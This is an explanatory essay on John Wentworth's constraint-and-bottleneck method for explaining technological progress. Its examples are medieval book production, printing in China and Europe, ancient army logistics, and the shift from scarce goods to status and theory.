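# "Technology Changes Constraints": John Wentworth's bottleneck method for explaining technological progress

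## How the method works: the handwritten book

"Technology Changes Constraints" is a short essay on technological progress that John Wentworth published in January 2020 on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Wentworth works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. In the podcast episode *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Filan (2022) introduced him as an independent researcher who focuses on formalizing abstraction. Wentworth still thinks in terms of bottlenecks. In *The Plan* (2025), one of his yearly research plans, he chooses problems by looking for "robust bottlenecks", obstacles on which many different approaches to alignment would get stuck.

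The essay describes a technology as something that removes some constraints on production and adds others. Every kind of production has constraints. A constraint is a limit that one input sets on output, however much of the other inputs is available. Relaxing a taut constraint raises output, while relaxing a slack one adds little or nothing. A technology matters if it relaxes a taut constraint, and another constraint then becomes the bottleneck.

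The essay is the first in a series. Its sequel, "Constraints & Slackness as a Worldview Generator", turns the essay's description into a procedure for forming hypotheses about whole economies. LessWrong's *Gears-Level* index page dates both to 25 January, five minutes apart.

### One book, two constraints

Wentworth's example is a book in medieval Europe before paper. An earlier post of Wentworth's, *Two Kinds of Technology Change*, which leans on the historian Fernand Braudel, has the key figure: the parchment for a 150-page book took the skins of 12 sheep. Assume also that copying the text takes a scribe 30 days. Then two lines describe the whole trade:

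12 × books ≤ sheep

30 × books ≤ copying days

If a book takes 12 sheep and 30 days of copying, a monastery with 15 sheep and 1,000 days of copying has enough sheep for 1.25 books and enough time for a little over 33. Output cannot exceed the smaller number, so the monastery makes one complete book and has 970 days of copying left over.

If we allow fractions of a book, one more sheep yields 1/12 of a book and one more day of copying yields nothing. Economists call this gain from one more unit of an input its shadow price. These shadow prices hold only over a range. At 400 sheep, the skins and the copying days would run out together. Beyond that point, another sheep would add nothing, while another day of copying would add 1/30 of a book.

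A printing press cuts the work from 30 days a book to 3. The second line becomes 3 × books ≤ copying days, which allows 333 books, but the monastery still makes one because it still has only 15 sheep. If it gets abundant paper instead of the press, the first line disappears, output rises to 33 books, and copying becomes the taut constraint. Adding the press then raises output by 300 books, to 333, whereas it added none without the paper.

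This is why Wentworth prefers to describe a technology by its constraints. Someone who tried to record "the effect of the press on output" would need a separate entry for every combination of other technologies. Ten inventions, each present or absent, would make 1,024 cases. The constraint description is modular. The press changes the copying line, paper changes the materials line, and solving the lines again gives the joint effect.

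The method can also represent machines that take labour to build before they produce anything. The press becomes a product with its own recipe, and a new constraint limits printed books to the capacity of the existing presses. If building the press takes 200 days (an invented figure), it saves labour only from the eighth book onward, since 200 + 3 × 8 is less than 30 × 8. A monastery with only enough parchment for one book would therefore save no labour by building a press. With abundant paper, the 800 days left after building the press are enough to print 266 books. A wholly new product is simpler to represent. The invention of the telegraph replaced the constraint "telegrams ≤ 0", which no quantity of copper or clerks could change, with a recipe for producing telegrams.

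### Where the mathematics comes from

The two lines above form a small linear program, a type of problem that Leonid Kantorovich and George Dantzig worked out in the 1930s and 1940s for planning production. The general problem is to find the list of outputs *x* that maximizes total value *c · x*, subject to *Ax ≤ b* and *x ≥ 0*, where *A* holds the recipes and *b* the stocks of inputs. The University of California, San Diego, course text *Linear Programming Notes VI* explains that the same data also define a second program, the dual, whose solution is the set of shadow prices.

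For the monastery, the dual problem is to find a price *s* per sheep and a price *d* per copying day, both measured in books, that make the whole stock, 15*s* + 1,000*d*, worth as little as possible. The inputs to one book must still be worth at least one book, so 12*s* + 30*d* ≥ 1. The stock is worth 33 books if all the value is on the days and 1.25 if it is all on the sheep. The minimum is therefore 1.25, with *s* at 1/12 and *d* at zero, and this equals the number of books the stock can produce. The zero price follows from a general theorem: at the optimum, an input can have a positive shadow price only if its constraint is tight. *Linear Programming complements*, an appendix to the manual for the energy-planning model TIMES, calls this "complementary slackness."

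More than one constraint can be taut at once. Van Roy and Mason's Stanford lecture notes describe a factory that makes cars and trucks. Its two assembly shops have spare capacity, so their shadow prices are zero. One percent more metal-stamping capacity would add $0.681 million to profit, and one percent more engine-assembly capacity would add $0.092 million. Both of these constraints are taut, the first about seven times as taut as the second, and the figures hold as long as the same two constraints bind.

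### From shadow prices to market prices

A shadow price is specific to one producer and doesn't appear on invoices, but willingness to pay connects it to market prices, which a historian could look up. The lecture text *marginal values* describes the shadow price as the extra profit from one more unit of a resource, and therefore as the price a factory planner should think fair. If a book sells for 120 pence (an invented price), a monastery short of parchment gains 10 pence from another skin, so it will buy one at 6 pence and refuse at 14. When many producers reason this way and trade freely, the market price settles near their common shadow price, and an outsider can use it to judge how taut a constraint is without seeing anyone's recipes.

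All this assumes a competitive market, in which no buyer or seller is large enough to set the price alone and nothing stops people from trading. A lord who owned every flock in the county, a guild that fixed scribes' wages or a law against lending at interest would each make the market price differ from the shadow price. Medieval economies had many guilds and usury laws, so old prices are imperfect evidence of how taut a constraint was.

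The monastery is also unusual in having a fixed stock of labour that it cannot sell. A commercial bookseller hires a scribe for 30 days only when there is parchment to write on, so no input sits idle or has a price of zero, and constraints can't simply be divided into taut and slack. Cost share, the fraction of a product's total cost that goes on one input, replaces that division. With a fixed recipe, a technology that cuts the need for an input by some percentage cuts total cost by that percentage multiplied by the input's cost share.

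Suppose, with invented prices, that parchment for a book costs 80 and copying costs 20. A press that cuts the cost of copying by 90% saves 18 out of 100, or 18%. If paper then reduces the cost of materials to 10, a handwritten book costs 30, two-thirds of it for copying, and the same press saves 18 out of 30, or 60%.

| Technology in use | Books from a fixed stock (15 sheep, 1,000 days) | Cost of one book, inputs bought as needed |
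|---|---|---|
| Parchment, hand copying | 1 | 80 + 20 = 100 |
| Parchment, press | 1 | 80 + 2 = 82 |
| Paper, hand copying | 33 | 10 + 20 = 30 |
| Paper, press | 333 | 10 + 2 = 12 |

A press invented before paper now comes out as "worth a little" instead of "useless". In the last row, where both technologies are in use, materials are the bottleneck again at 83% of the cost, so the next inventor would do better to work on cheaper paper than on a faster press.

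Buyers' tastes fit the pattern. Wentworth observes in *Two Kinds of Technology Change* that while parchment cost far more than the writing on it, it made sense to want beautiful script, which added relatively little to the price. Once paper had made books cheaper, writing became the main expense. Cost share measures the value of a modest change in an input, so it can miss how essential the input is. Ink, for example, was a tiny part of a book's cost, but no book could be made without it.

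### Why the useful inventions are harder to find

Wentworth concludes that technologies that relax taut constraints should be harder to find than those that relax slack ones. Whoever relaxes a taut constraint profits at once, so many people will have tried already and found the easy solutions. Relaxing a slack constraint earns nothing, so nobody looks very hard for ways to do it, and such ideas can go unused for centuries. This reasoning applies what Wentworth calls the generalized efficient markets principle, which holds that big windfalls will not be easy to get because someone else would have taken them.

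In the earlier post, Wentworth describes Edison's lightbulb and the Wright brothers' aeroplane as meeting a demand that already existed. Many people had tried and failed to meet it, and adoption was quick once a design worked. By contrast, he says, people thought of steam engines, submarines and mechanical computers long before anyone would pay for them. He pictures constraints as flat surfaces that bound the space of possible production, with incentives pushing producers into a corner where some of the surfaces meet. A small change in prices leaves producers in the same corner, but a larger one moves them abruptly to another, where an old and neglected technology may be the best one available.

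Readers disputed some of the examples. One replied that Charles Babbage's calculating engines failed for lack of precisely machined gears, regardless of demand. Another made the same argument about the brass in Thomas Newcomen's steam engine. Wentworth answered that earlier demand for steam engines would have led someone to a design that tolerated cruder parts. He may be right, but this is hard to test because nobody looked for such designs. A more serious objection is that the price change that makes an old idea profitable often comes from another invention, as cheap books came from paper, so insight is still the ultimate limit. The constraint method is compatible with this, since it is meant to identify which inventions will matter and when, and does little to explain where they come from. But the objection does weaken the earlier post's stronger claim that prices, not insight, were the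 limiting factor for printing.

### Prices as gears

Wentworth presents the method as a gears-level model, one that states a system's internal parts and how each acts on the next. *Gears vs Behavior* contrasts this with a statistical model that predicts how a wheel turns from how someone turns a crank. The statistical model may be extremely accurate without showing whether the box between crank and wheel contains three gears or five, and it fails as soon as someone throws a switch that disconnects them.

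The economic example is the Phillips curve. In almost a century of data, unemployment was low when inflation was high. Central banks that tried to use this pattern in the 1970s got high inflation and high unemployment together. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had predicted that the pattern would break down, because their models started from what individuals would come to expect.

The book example has gears in this sense. Besides the number of books, it predicts details of the trade that one could check, such as idle copyists in the monastery or parchment's share of a bookseller's accounts. Valentine, who introduced the term on LessWrong in 2017, proposed testing whether someone who forgets one quantity can work it out from the rest. The book example passes this test, since if there are 15 sheep, 1.25 books and copying time to spare, each book must need 12 skins.

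A price can count as a gear because it sums up in one number how a material's supply affects the buyer. In *anatomy of a gear*, Wentworth points out that a metal gear contains an immense number of moving atoms, yet only its speed of rotation matters to the rest of the gearbox. A good gear is a part whose influence on everything else fits into a few numbers. Parchment may be expensive because of sheep disease, demand for wool or a shortage of skilled parchment-makers, but the bookseller responds to the price in the same way whatever the cause. This only works if the price is an adequate summary. Wentworth's counterexample is a preindustrial smith whose suppliers all sold different materials as iron. The smith had to know how each supplier worked, because he could have learned little from a price per pound.

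A price is never a root cause, for the same reason. Something else sets it, and the remedy depends on what that is. Suppose capital (machines, buildings and other produced goods used in production, and the money to pay for them) is scarce. Banks will help if the only problem is that savers and borrowers have trouble finding each other. They will do little if population growth uses up every surplus, or if courts do not protect property.

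### From one resource to a hypothesis about an economy

"Constraints & Slackness as a Worldview Generator" applies the same thinking to inputs that nearly every industry uses. Wentworth counts "4.5" steps, where the half step is a check.

1. Pick a very general resource. Capital, labour, transport, energy and fertile land are the obvious ones, and Wentworth adds coordination and communication.
2. Work out what would happen if it became more taut. With scarcer capital, people would do by hand more of the tasks that machines could do, and investments would earn higher returns.
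3. Compare this with the prices that people actually paid and the technologies they used, across many industries.
4. Check that the industries agree. If capital is the right gear, mills, looms and mines should all show its scarcity, and should pay roughly similar rates for it.
5. Generalize to things not yet observed: which inventions should catch on, which should fail, and which constraints should tighten next.

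The check in the fourth step is the method's main safeguard against false explanations, because almost any single case of a neglected machine will fit some story about a scarce input. If weavers in a region ignored the machines while its millers bought them, a general shortage of capital is a poor explanation, and something particular to weaving is a better one. Agreement across industries is weaker evidence than disagreement, because a law or prejudice that affected every trade would produce a similar pattern. One commenter noted that the method assumes people want more output. According to Karl Popper, the government of ancient Sparta valued stability above everything and tried to prevent growth, so an unused technology there would not be evidence of a scarce input.

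### Substitution and new constraints

The recipe of 12 skins and 30 days per book is rigid, but real scribes had choices. Suppose a smaller, slower script needs 8 skins and 45 days (invented figures again). Fifteen sheep then yield 1.875 books instead of 1.25, and the copying takes about 84 days. Copying time that looked worthless has replaced some of the parchment. Medieval scribes did much the same when they scraped old manuscripts clean and wrote on them again. Using more of one input to make up for less of another is called substitution. Where it is easy, every input has some positive shadow price, and constraints vary in how taut they are instead of being either taut or slack. Cost share still works as a measure for small changes. For large ones it tends to understate the saving, because producers also shift toward whatever has become cheap.

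The other limit is what a technology requires. A press needs metal type, money up front, and enough readers who want the same text. Banking relaxes a shortage of capital, as Wentworth noted in reply to a reader, but requires enforceable contracts and people with a surplus to lend. Producers will adopt a technology only if the constraints it brings are less taut than the ones it removes. However, a technology's requirements are much easier to list after it has failed, when any overlooked requirement can serve as the explanation. Wentworth suggests that the need for capital kept movable type from spreading in China as it did in Europe, since a printing shop needs a great deal of capital and a scribe hardly any.

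## Two historical cases: printing in China and Europe, and the supply of armies

### Three explanations for the fate of Bi Sheng's type

Around 1045 Bi Sheng, a commoner in Song-dynasty China, made printing type by cutting characters into clay and firing them. A printer could set the pieces into a page, print it and reuse them for the next. Gutenberg began printing with metal type in Mainz four centuries later, and the technique spread across Europe within decades, but most Chinese printers went on carving each page into a block of wood. Wentworth, who spells the name "Pi Cheng", offers three explanations for this difference, each based on a different taut constraint.

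He favours the explanation that Chinese labour was cheap relative to capital, of which a printing shop needs far more than a scribe does. If so, interest rates should have been higher and wages lower in Bi Sheng's China than in Gutenberg's Europe. Another possibility is that the writing material made up most of a book's cost, as parchment once did in Europe, in which case paper should have been expensive compared with a copyist's pay. Or there may have been too few readers. Printers would then have had to cut prices steeply to sell a large edition, and literate people should have earned much more than illiterate people.

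Wentworth proposed checking the market prices of labour and capital in the two regions, but said in the essay's sequel that he would not do it himself. Economic historians have since published enough to try part of that check.

### Interest rates and wages

The interest rates fit the capital explanation. Liu (2026), in *A Millennium of (Un)Change*, collected about 15,000 Chinese loan transactions from 618 to 1911. The official ceiling stayed between 36% and 48% a year, but rates in actual contracts stayed at 70% to 100% for about seven hundred years. They then fell from about 50% in the fifteenth century to 20% in the twentieth, so Bi Sheng lived when borrowing was expensive. Van Zanden (2008), in *The road to the Industrial Revolution*, cites a somewhat lower "normal" rate of 4% a month, or 48% a year without compounding, for the area around Lake Tai before 1367.

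Gutenberg borrowed at a much lower interest rate. According to *Gutenberg and his time in data*, a chronology of his life, he took out a loan of 150 guilders at 5% in 1448. A few years later, the Mainz lawyer Johannes Fust lent him 800 guilders to set up a workshop and pay assistants. A year's interest on 800 guilders would be 40 guilders at 5% and 384 at 48%.

These loans carried different risks. Liu's contracts record everyday borrowing by common people, whose lenders had to allow for default, whereas a relative arranged Gutenberg's loan. A Song printer with property to pledge might have paid well under 70%, but risk probably doesn't explain all of a tenfold gap. The dates are a bigger problem. The low European rates that van Zanden describes emerged during the thirteenth century, and there are few observations from before 1250, so a European inventor in 1045 might have found credit as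 expensive as Bi Sheng did.

Wages are harder to compare. In *Wages, prices, and living standards in China, 1738–1925*, Allen, Bassino and colleagues converted the daily pay of unskilled workers into grams of silver. In the eighteenth century, wages were highest in London and lowest in Beijing, but those in Milan and Leipzig were not appreciably higher than in Beijing, Canton or Suzhou. Leipzig was a centre of the German book trade at the time, so printers were using movable type in a city where unskilled wages were roughly the same as in China.

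That counts against any general rule that cheap labour stops printers from adopting movable type, but it does not show what labour cost in 1045, almost seven centuries before the series begins, or even in 1450. The Black Death and the arrival of American silver both changed European wages in between. Allen and colleagues also urge "extreme caution" with the official Chinese wage lists, in which many counties report identical figures that may reflect policy more than the market.

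The missing wages may matter less than they seem to. Type is made by labour, so it is cheap to make where wages are low. If we measure costs in days of work, the wage cancels out, and the cost of owning a set of type depends mainly on the interest rate.

### Woodblocks had already replaced the scribe

Wentworth's essay leaves out two facts about China. First, paper had been in use there for most of a thousand years when Bi Sheng made his type, which greatly weakens the explanation from materials. Second, Chinese printers already had woodblocks. The oldest surviving dated printed book, a copy of the Diamond Sutra, is from 868. A carved block can print many copies of a page without a scribe, so the copying constraint was already fairly slack, and Bi Sheng's type had to compete with the block.

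This complicates the capital explanation, because a block is capital too. A publisher has to pay for the carving before selling any copies. A skilled carver could cut about 150 characters a day, and a full block held 378, so each page took about two and a half days. In an invented example, a printer needs 60,000 pieces of type, carvers make them at the same speed, and setting a page takes half a day. Making the type then takes 400 days of work and saves two days on every new page, so the printer recovers the work after 200 new pages. If the printer borrowed the money, interest at 5% a year is equivalent to 20 days of work annually, or the savings from 10 new pages. At 70%, it is equivalent to 280 days, or 140 pages. Expensive credit is a handicap here, but a busy shop could overcome it.

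Reprints matter more, because a publisher who has kept the blocks can print another fifty copies whenever buyers turn up, whereas type has gone back into its cases and someone must set each page again. On the same figures, setting the type for five printings takes as much labour as carving the block once, even if the type itself was free. Blocks also let a publisher print in small batches and keep less money tied up in unsold copies, which matters most where interest rates are high. UCLA's coursebook on the history of the book says that carving makes sense for texts that stay the same and go through many printings. Buddhist scriptures and the Confucian classics, which candidates for the civil service had to study, were such texts.

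Angeles (2016), in *The great divergence and the economics of printing*, modelled the choice between block printing and movable type, taking the Chinese script into account. In the model, block printing is the rational choice for commercial publishers, except in particular circumstances that closely match the historical record of movable type's use in China. Blocks did not make printing more expensive, so Angeles concludes that they cannot explain why China produced far fewer books than Europe.

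This result supports Wentworth's method but weakens his preferred explanation. The method predicts that few people will use an invention that relaxes a slack constraint, and movable type in China fits that well. But the method would predict this even if capital were not scarce. The difference in the number of books still needs explaining, and the third hypothesis, that there were too few readers, now looks more promising than it did at first.

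The evidence on readers is indirect. Van Zanden (2009), in *The skill premium and the ‘Great Divergence’*, compared the pay of skilled and unskilled building workers. By the fifteenth century the extra pay for skill was much lower in western Europe than in most of the world, though southern China was similar. The southern Chinese wages show no sign of a general shortage of skill, but a carpenter's pay is a poor guide to how many people could read. The number of readers was also not fixed. *Technological Change and the Market for Books, 1450-1550* (2025) finds that the economics of the press encouraged European printers to make shorter and simpler books for poorer, less literate buyers. Printing may therefore have created some of the demand that made it profitable.

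### Other explanations

Some of Wentworth's readers thought the type itself was the problem. Bi Sheng's ceramic pieces took skilled labour to make and wore out quickly, while Gutenberg's hand mould let one metalworker cast lead letters in quantity. On this view, the supply of letters was the taut constraint. This may explain why Bi Sheng's own version failed, but durable metal type did not displace woodblocks either, though Chinese printers were casting it by the twelfth century and Koreans also had it well before Gutenberg.

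Others pointed to the number of characters. The University of Oxford's *Movable type* puts it at about forty thousand and says that movable type was seldom practical or economical for East Asian languages until large-scale modern printing. One reader objected that, with lead casting, Chinese characters are almost as easy to make as Latin ones, and that the slow work of setting a page is spread over hundreds or thousands of copies. Chinese and Japanese printers did adopt European-style presses in the nineteenth century. On both views, whether movable type is practical depends on the length of the print run, because the extra work of setting a page from a large character set matters little when the run is long.

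A third objection was that Chinese rulers may not have wanted growth. The reader who raised it cited an official campaign against large ships and coastal settlement. But official fear of foreign trade is not evidence of hostility to books, and government presses in China competed for sales with private and commercial ones.

Wentworth suggested that if capital was scarce, the cause could have been population growth, weak institutions or a failure to match savers with borrowers, but he admitted that he had not studied which mattered most. The last of these looks the least likely. A presentation at the Hoover Institution (2025) traces pawnshops back to the Tang dynasty and describes Song dealers in gold, silver and remittances who also made loans. It also argues that lending markets were competitive under the Qing and the Republic, though that was much later than the Song. Van Zanden gives some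 support to the institutional explanation, since his measures suggest that western Europe had relatively well-developed market institutions from the late Middle Ages, while China's became relatively efficient in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. However, Liu argues that high interest rates discouraged borrowing, which made banking less profitable and delayed the growth of banks, so the lack of banks may have been partly a result of expensive capital as well as a cause.

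Wentworth also suggested checking whether the shortage appears in every industry, as a general shortage should, but this has not been done. A comment under *Two Kinds of Technology Change* extends the capital explanation to windmills, watermills and artillery, but gives no counts for either region.

### Feeding an army in the desert

The supply of armies is an easier case, because men and horses need about as much food and water now as they did in antiquity. In *Transportation as a Constraint*, another post in the series, Wentworth takes figures from Donald Engels's book *Alexander the Great and the Logistics of the Macedonian Army*. In 332 BC Alexander's army had to cross 150 miles of desert in the Sinai, which took seven days. A soldier marching in such heat needs about 20 lb of water a day, or 140 lb for the crossing. Adding 3 lb of food a day and at least 50 lb of armour and weapons makes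 a load that nobody can carry 20 miles a day.

Horses don't solve the supply problem. A horse carries about 200 lb and needs 20 lb of food and 80 lb of water a day, so in a desert it consumes its load in two days. It can go farther only if it finds food or water along the way.

| On the route | Taken from the load each day | Days until the load is gone | Distance at 20 miles a day |
|---|---|---|---|
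| No water or grazing | 100 lb | 2 | 40 miles |
| Water | 20 lb | 10 | 200 miles |
| Water and grazing | 10 lb | 20 | 400 miles |

At these distances the horse arrives with nothing left for anyone else, so Wentworth halves them to get a practical range. The number of horses needed rises steeply near the limit. After *d* days in the desert, a horse has 200 − 100*d* pounds to spare, and each soldier has needed 23*d* pounds. A one-day march takes about one horse for every four men, a day and a half takes seven horses for ten men, and 1.9 days takes more than four horses per man. For two days, no number is enough. If men and horses can drink from wells on the way, a seven-day march needs only about one horse for three men. Water was the taut constraint in the Sinai, so even ample grain would not have got an army across without wells.

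Ships removed the limit, because a large merchant vessel carried 400 tons, as much as 4,000 horses. The ship's advantage was even greater on a seven-day desert march, where horses would deliver nothing, while one ship could carry the food and water of nearly 5,000 soldiers. Wentworth concludes that an army could starve if it lost its fleet or ports, and that away from friendly water it had to seize grain from enemies or buy it from nearby allies. Alexander often arranged for supplies to be waiting along his route.

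One reader pointed out that two days is not strictly a limit, since carriers can build up depots ahead of the army, but the supplies needed then grow exponentially with distance. If depots are ten miles apart, a horse carrying 200 lb consumes 100 lb on the round trip and leaves the other 100 lb at the next depot. Half of the supplies are therefore used up at each stage, and about one pound of every thousand remains after ten stages.

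The second example is Alexander's march through the Gedrosian desert, on the coast of what is now Pakistan and Iran. In Wentworth's telling, a fleet was supposed to supply the army as it had in the Sinai, but neither Alexander nor his commanders knew about the monsoon, which blows steadily one way for half the year. The ships never caught up, and three-quarters of the soldiers died.

The history is less certain than this. The post dates the march to 327 BC, but it took place in 325. The death toll goes back to Plutarch, who wrote about four centuries later that less than a quarter of Alexander's fighting force came back from India, a figure that includes losses outside the desert. Arrian, who drew on the fleet's admiral Nearchus, says that Alexander wanted to outdo Cyrus and Semiramis, who were supposed to have lost armies there. He also says that Alexander wanted to stay near the fleet to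 supply it, which is nearly the reverse of the plan in Wentworth's account. The monsoon is therefore one interpretation of the disaster. Either way, the example shows that ships need a wind in the right direction, a constraint that the arithmetic for horses leaves out.

### When transport holds production back

Wentworth asked readers to work out whether transport limited the size of ancient cities, and gave Braudel's estimate that 5,000 square metres of wheat feed one person for a year. One reader calculated that a city of a million would need a circle of farmland with a radius of about 25 miles. If a horse could find water and grazing, it could travel from the edge to the city and back in two and a half days and would eat an eighth of its load, a loss that seems bearable.

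But farmers also need to eat some of what they grow. If they could spare only a tenth of the harvest (an invented figure), the city would need ten times the land and a radius of 79 miles, and the horse would eat about 40% of its load. Overland transport would therefore have severely constrained a city of that size. Ancient Rome, which may have had a million people, depended on grain shipped by sea.

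Wentworth's rule of thumb for the present day is that transport becomes taut when it reaches 10–20% of cost. Below that it usually doesn't limit production, and above it people start to make things elsewhere or use something else. He supports this with US figures from around 2020. Moving fresh produce cost 7 to 20 cents a pound, and the same kinds sold for 70 to 100 cents a pound at a shop near him. He puts transport's share of the price at 10–20%, though the extremes would allow anything from 7% to 29%. Commuting half an hour each way takes up an eighth of an eight-hour working day. Transport made up 5.6% of the US economy on a narrow official measure and 8.9% on a broader one, neither of which counts commuting time.

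He admits that this is not much data, and most of it is the wrong kind because it records what people pay for transport. The rule is about the point at which they stop paying, which depends on the alternatives. If tomatoes cost 50 cents a pound to grow in a distant valley and 90 cents in a local greenhouse, buyers will accept up to 40 cents of transport, or 44% of the total, before they switch. If a local farm can grow them for 60 cents, buyers will switch when transport reaches 10 cents, or 17%. Cost share is still useful for judging what cheaper transport would be worth, but that value rises smoothly with the share and doesn't jump at 10%.

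Commuting is weak evidence for another reason. The physicist Cesare Marchetti argued in 1994 that people in very different societies spend about an hour a day travelling. If so, faster transport mostly leads them to live farther from work, and the share of their time spent travelling stays the same however much the constraint loosens. A reader's example of skyscrapers is better because it concerns an actual stopping point. He wrote that developers stop adding floors when lifts take up 30–40% of the building's footprint and 2–10% of its energy costs. The first figure is well above Wentworth's range and the second is mostly below it, though the reader thought they roughly matched.

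### Portals

Wentworth imagines pairs of portals that carry anything between them at the speed of light, over any distance, to show how far transport still is from being free. People would no longer need to live near their work, and companies would put factories and offices wherever land was cheap. A house could have wilderness behind it and a city street in front. Roads would disappear, and most goods would come straight from the farm or factory.

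Other constraints would tighten. Anyone could visit Disneyland for the evening, so it would have to charge high prices to limit crowds. Security would become urgent, because a smuggled portal could let anyone in. Diseases would spread faster. Governments that rule a territory might give way to ones that control access to a network of portals.

Some of these predictions depend on details of the device. One reader expected buildings to stay close together to share water pipes and power lines, and another replied that portals could carry those too. A third noted that cheap transport makes it easier both to crowd into cities and to leave them. Knowing that a constraint has gone slack is not enough to predict whether people will crowd in or leave, because that depends on what they wanted from living near one another.

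## What becomes scarce when goods, data and communication become cheap

Goods, data and communication have become much cheaper, and Wentworth devotes a post to each. He thinks status has replaced goods as the constraint, theory has replaced data, and coordination has replaced communication.

### A machine that copies anything

The post on goods takes its premise from *Business as Usual, During Alterations*, a story by Ralph Williams published in *Astounding Science Fiction* in July 1958. Two small machines turn up one morning on the steps of a city hall. Each has two pans and a button, and copies whatever a person puts on one pan onto the other. A duplicator can also copy another duplicator. The narrator, who manages a department store, sells his first duplicators for $19.98 and by evening can't sell them at $1.50. Anyone can copy a ten-dollar bill, so cash loses its value almost at once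 and the store sells on credit.

The economy doesn't collapse, and the narrator describes the result as the "same old rat race, only twice as furious." That night a car executive announces on television that the industry needs about six times as many engineers, draftsmen and designers as it has. A grocer plans to stock one each of thousands of delicacies, since people soon tire of identical dinners.

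Wentworth thinks the real economy is converging on this world. Anyone can already copy music and video for next to nothing, and design and engineering now make up most of the cost of many physical products. In his view, status stays scarce. A duplicator could copy a college degree certificate but not the achievement behind it. Likewise, much of what people pay for a phone or a pair of Converse shoes is for the social standing that comes with the logo. Wentworth calls this "badge value", an idea he takes from a talk by the advertising executive Rory Sutherland.

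A badge of status is worth something only while other people lack it, so competition for badges is zero-sum. Wentworth argues that once people have made everything they can abundant, the only scarce things left are those that nobody can produce more of, such as status. Anyone who still wants to get rich then has a reason to create artificial scarcity, for instance by lobbying for laws that keep competitors out, which economists call rent-seeking. He suggests that people can produce more status by creating more subcultures. A barista at a fashionable coffee shop ranks high among hipsters and Janet Yellen, a former chair of the US central bank, ranks high among economists, though neither has status in the other's group. If people care mainly about their own circle, both can be near the top. He therefore expects subcultures to multiply, and people to quickly adopt any technology that helps create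 them.

The elimination leaves out the making of originals, which is central to the story. Someone has to make the originals that a duplicator copies, so the car industry wants engineers, and Tabler, in a review of *Business As Usual During Alterations*, sees power shifting to creators and craftsmen. Design is not zero-sum, because a better refrigerator benefits everyone who copies it. One character also expects the law to require a royalty on copies. This would be artificial scarcity of the kind Wentworth warns about, but it would also pay designers, so it might relax the constraint on originals while tightening the one on copies.

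Some of Wentworth's readers said they would stop competing for status. One had taken a degree only to get a good job, and would probably have studied botany if material goods had been free. This reader pointed to retirees and to the FIRE movement ("financial independence, retire early"), whose members save until they no longer need to work. Another argued that even with artificial scarcity, everyone's real income would be much higher than before. If both are right, status could still be the taut constraint for people who keep competing, but the competition would matter much less than Wentworth suggests. A third reader doubted that people could escape the competition through subcultures, because the cheap communication that helps a small group form also lets outsiders flood in and dilute what its members cared about.

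### Goods and lobbying in the US figures

Wentworth makes two checkable claims here. The first is that materials and manufacturing have steadily fallen as a fraction of economic output. FRED's *Shares of gross domestic product*, a table of official US data, covers consumer spending on goods. The Chicago Fed, BloombergQuint's *Manufacturing Is Now Smallest Share of U.S. Economy in 72 Years* and the National Association of Manufacturers' *Manufacturing in the United States* give figures for manufacturing.

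| Share of US GDP | Consumer spending on goods | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 39.0% | 27% |
| 2007 | 23.3% | 12.1% |
| 2019 | 21.0% | 11% (second quarter) |
| Latest | 21.4% (2024) | 9.5% (third quarter of 2025) |

The claim holds, though the share spent on goods has fallen slowly since 2000, when it was 23.9%. Americans did not buy fewer goods. Brookings' *U.S. Manufacturing* found that manufacturing's share of the economy stayed constant after adjusting for prices. That result is shaky, because an economist consulted for BloombergQuint's *Shares of Real GDP Don't Give the Real Story of Manufacturing* (2018) called the calculation behind such long-run shares mistaken. Martin Baily, who co-wrote the Brookings paper, conceded that "constant" may be an overstatement but stood by the main point, that the relative price of manufactured goods had fallen. For example, the Chicago Fed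 found that new car prices rose 1.7% a year between 1980 and 2009 while consumer prices in general rose 3.7%, which made new cars over 40% cheaper in relative terms.

Goods became less of a constraint, but the money saved on them didn't obviously go to status. According to *Manufacturing Efficiency and Falling Consumer Prices = Manufacturing's Falling Share of GDP* (2011), services that cost $100 in 1947 cost $1,250 by 2010, while durable goods that cost $100 rose only to $314. Machines have saved less human work in services such as nursing, so working time is a strong alternative to status as the next constraint. Badge value is also hard to find in these figures. A shoe with a famous logo counts as spending on goods at its full retail price, so a growing premium for logos would have pushed up the share of goods.

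Wentworth's second claim, made in 2020, was that spending on lobbying had levelled off over the previous decade but was still several orders of magnitude higher than fifty years earlier. It has since risen sharply. In *Lobbying firms took in a record $5 billion in 2025*, OpenSecrets, which tracks money in US politics, put the federal total for 2025 at $5.08 billion, up 14% in a year, or 11% after inflation. Bloomberg Government put it at about $5.3 billion. Scholtens reported in *Spending on lobbying reached record $4.4 billion in 2024* (2025) that the upward trend began in 2016, so it was already under way when Wentworth wrote.

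Cheap goods are a doubtful explanation for the long rise in lobbying. Many large companies hired their first lobbyists in the 1970s, and New America's *There Wasn’t Always This Much Corporate Lobbying* connects this with the growing cost of complying with regulations, slower growth and rising wages. Goods made up 29.2% of GDP in every year from 1972 to 1976, so their share was not falling at the time. The political scientist Lee Drutman argues in *The Business Of America is Lobbying* (2012) that companies come to Washington for many reasons, and that once they have an office there they learn to value lobbying more. If so, lobbying spending would grow regardless of what happened to the price of goods.

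The recent jump in lobbying has more to do with artificial scarcity, since Bloomberg Government counted 42% more filings on trade in 2025, a year of new tariffs. According to the Washington Examiner's *The New Golden Age of lobbying*, companies need to watch Washington more closely to avoid tariffs, get subsidies or adjust regulations in their favour. But the totals combine companies seeking tariff exemptions, which would remove a barrier, with companies that want the tariffs kept. Lobbying spending is also only about one-sixtieth of 1% of GDP, though that doesn't settle how much artificial scarcity there is, because a cheap campaign can win a very valuable law.

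### The returning bombers

Wentworth begins his discussion of data with a well-known story about Abraham Wald, a mathematician at Columbia University's Statistical Research Group during the Second World War. Officers recorded where returning bombers had bullet holes and wanted to put armour where the holes were most common. Wald told them to armour the places with the fewest holes, because the planes hit there had not come back.

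Wentworth treats data and theory as two inputs to useful insight, where theory includes background knowledge and interpretation. Gathering the data took a lot of work, since people had to inspect hundreds of planes after each mission and send the figures to New York. He guesses that the theory took Wald a day at most, and concludes that data was the taut constraint.

In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman found very little evidence for the best parts of the legend, and Wald's eight surviving memoranda give no advice about armour. A postscript does support the core of the story. W. Allen Wallis, who recorded the group's history, wrote that the military was inclined to protect the parts of the aircraft with the most hits, and that Wald devised methods for estimating how vulnerable each part really was.

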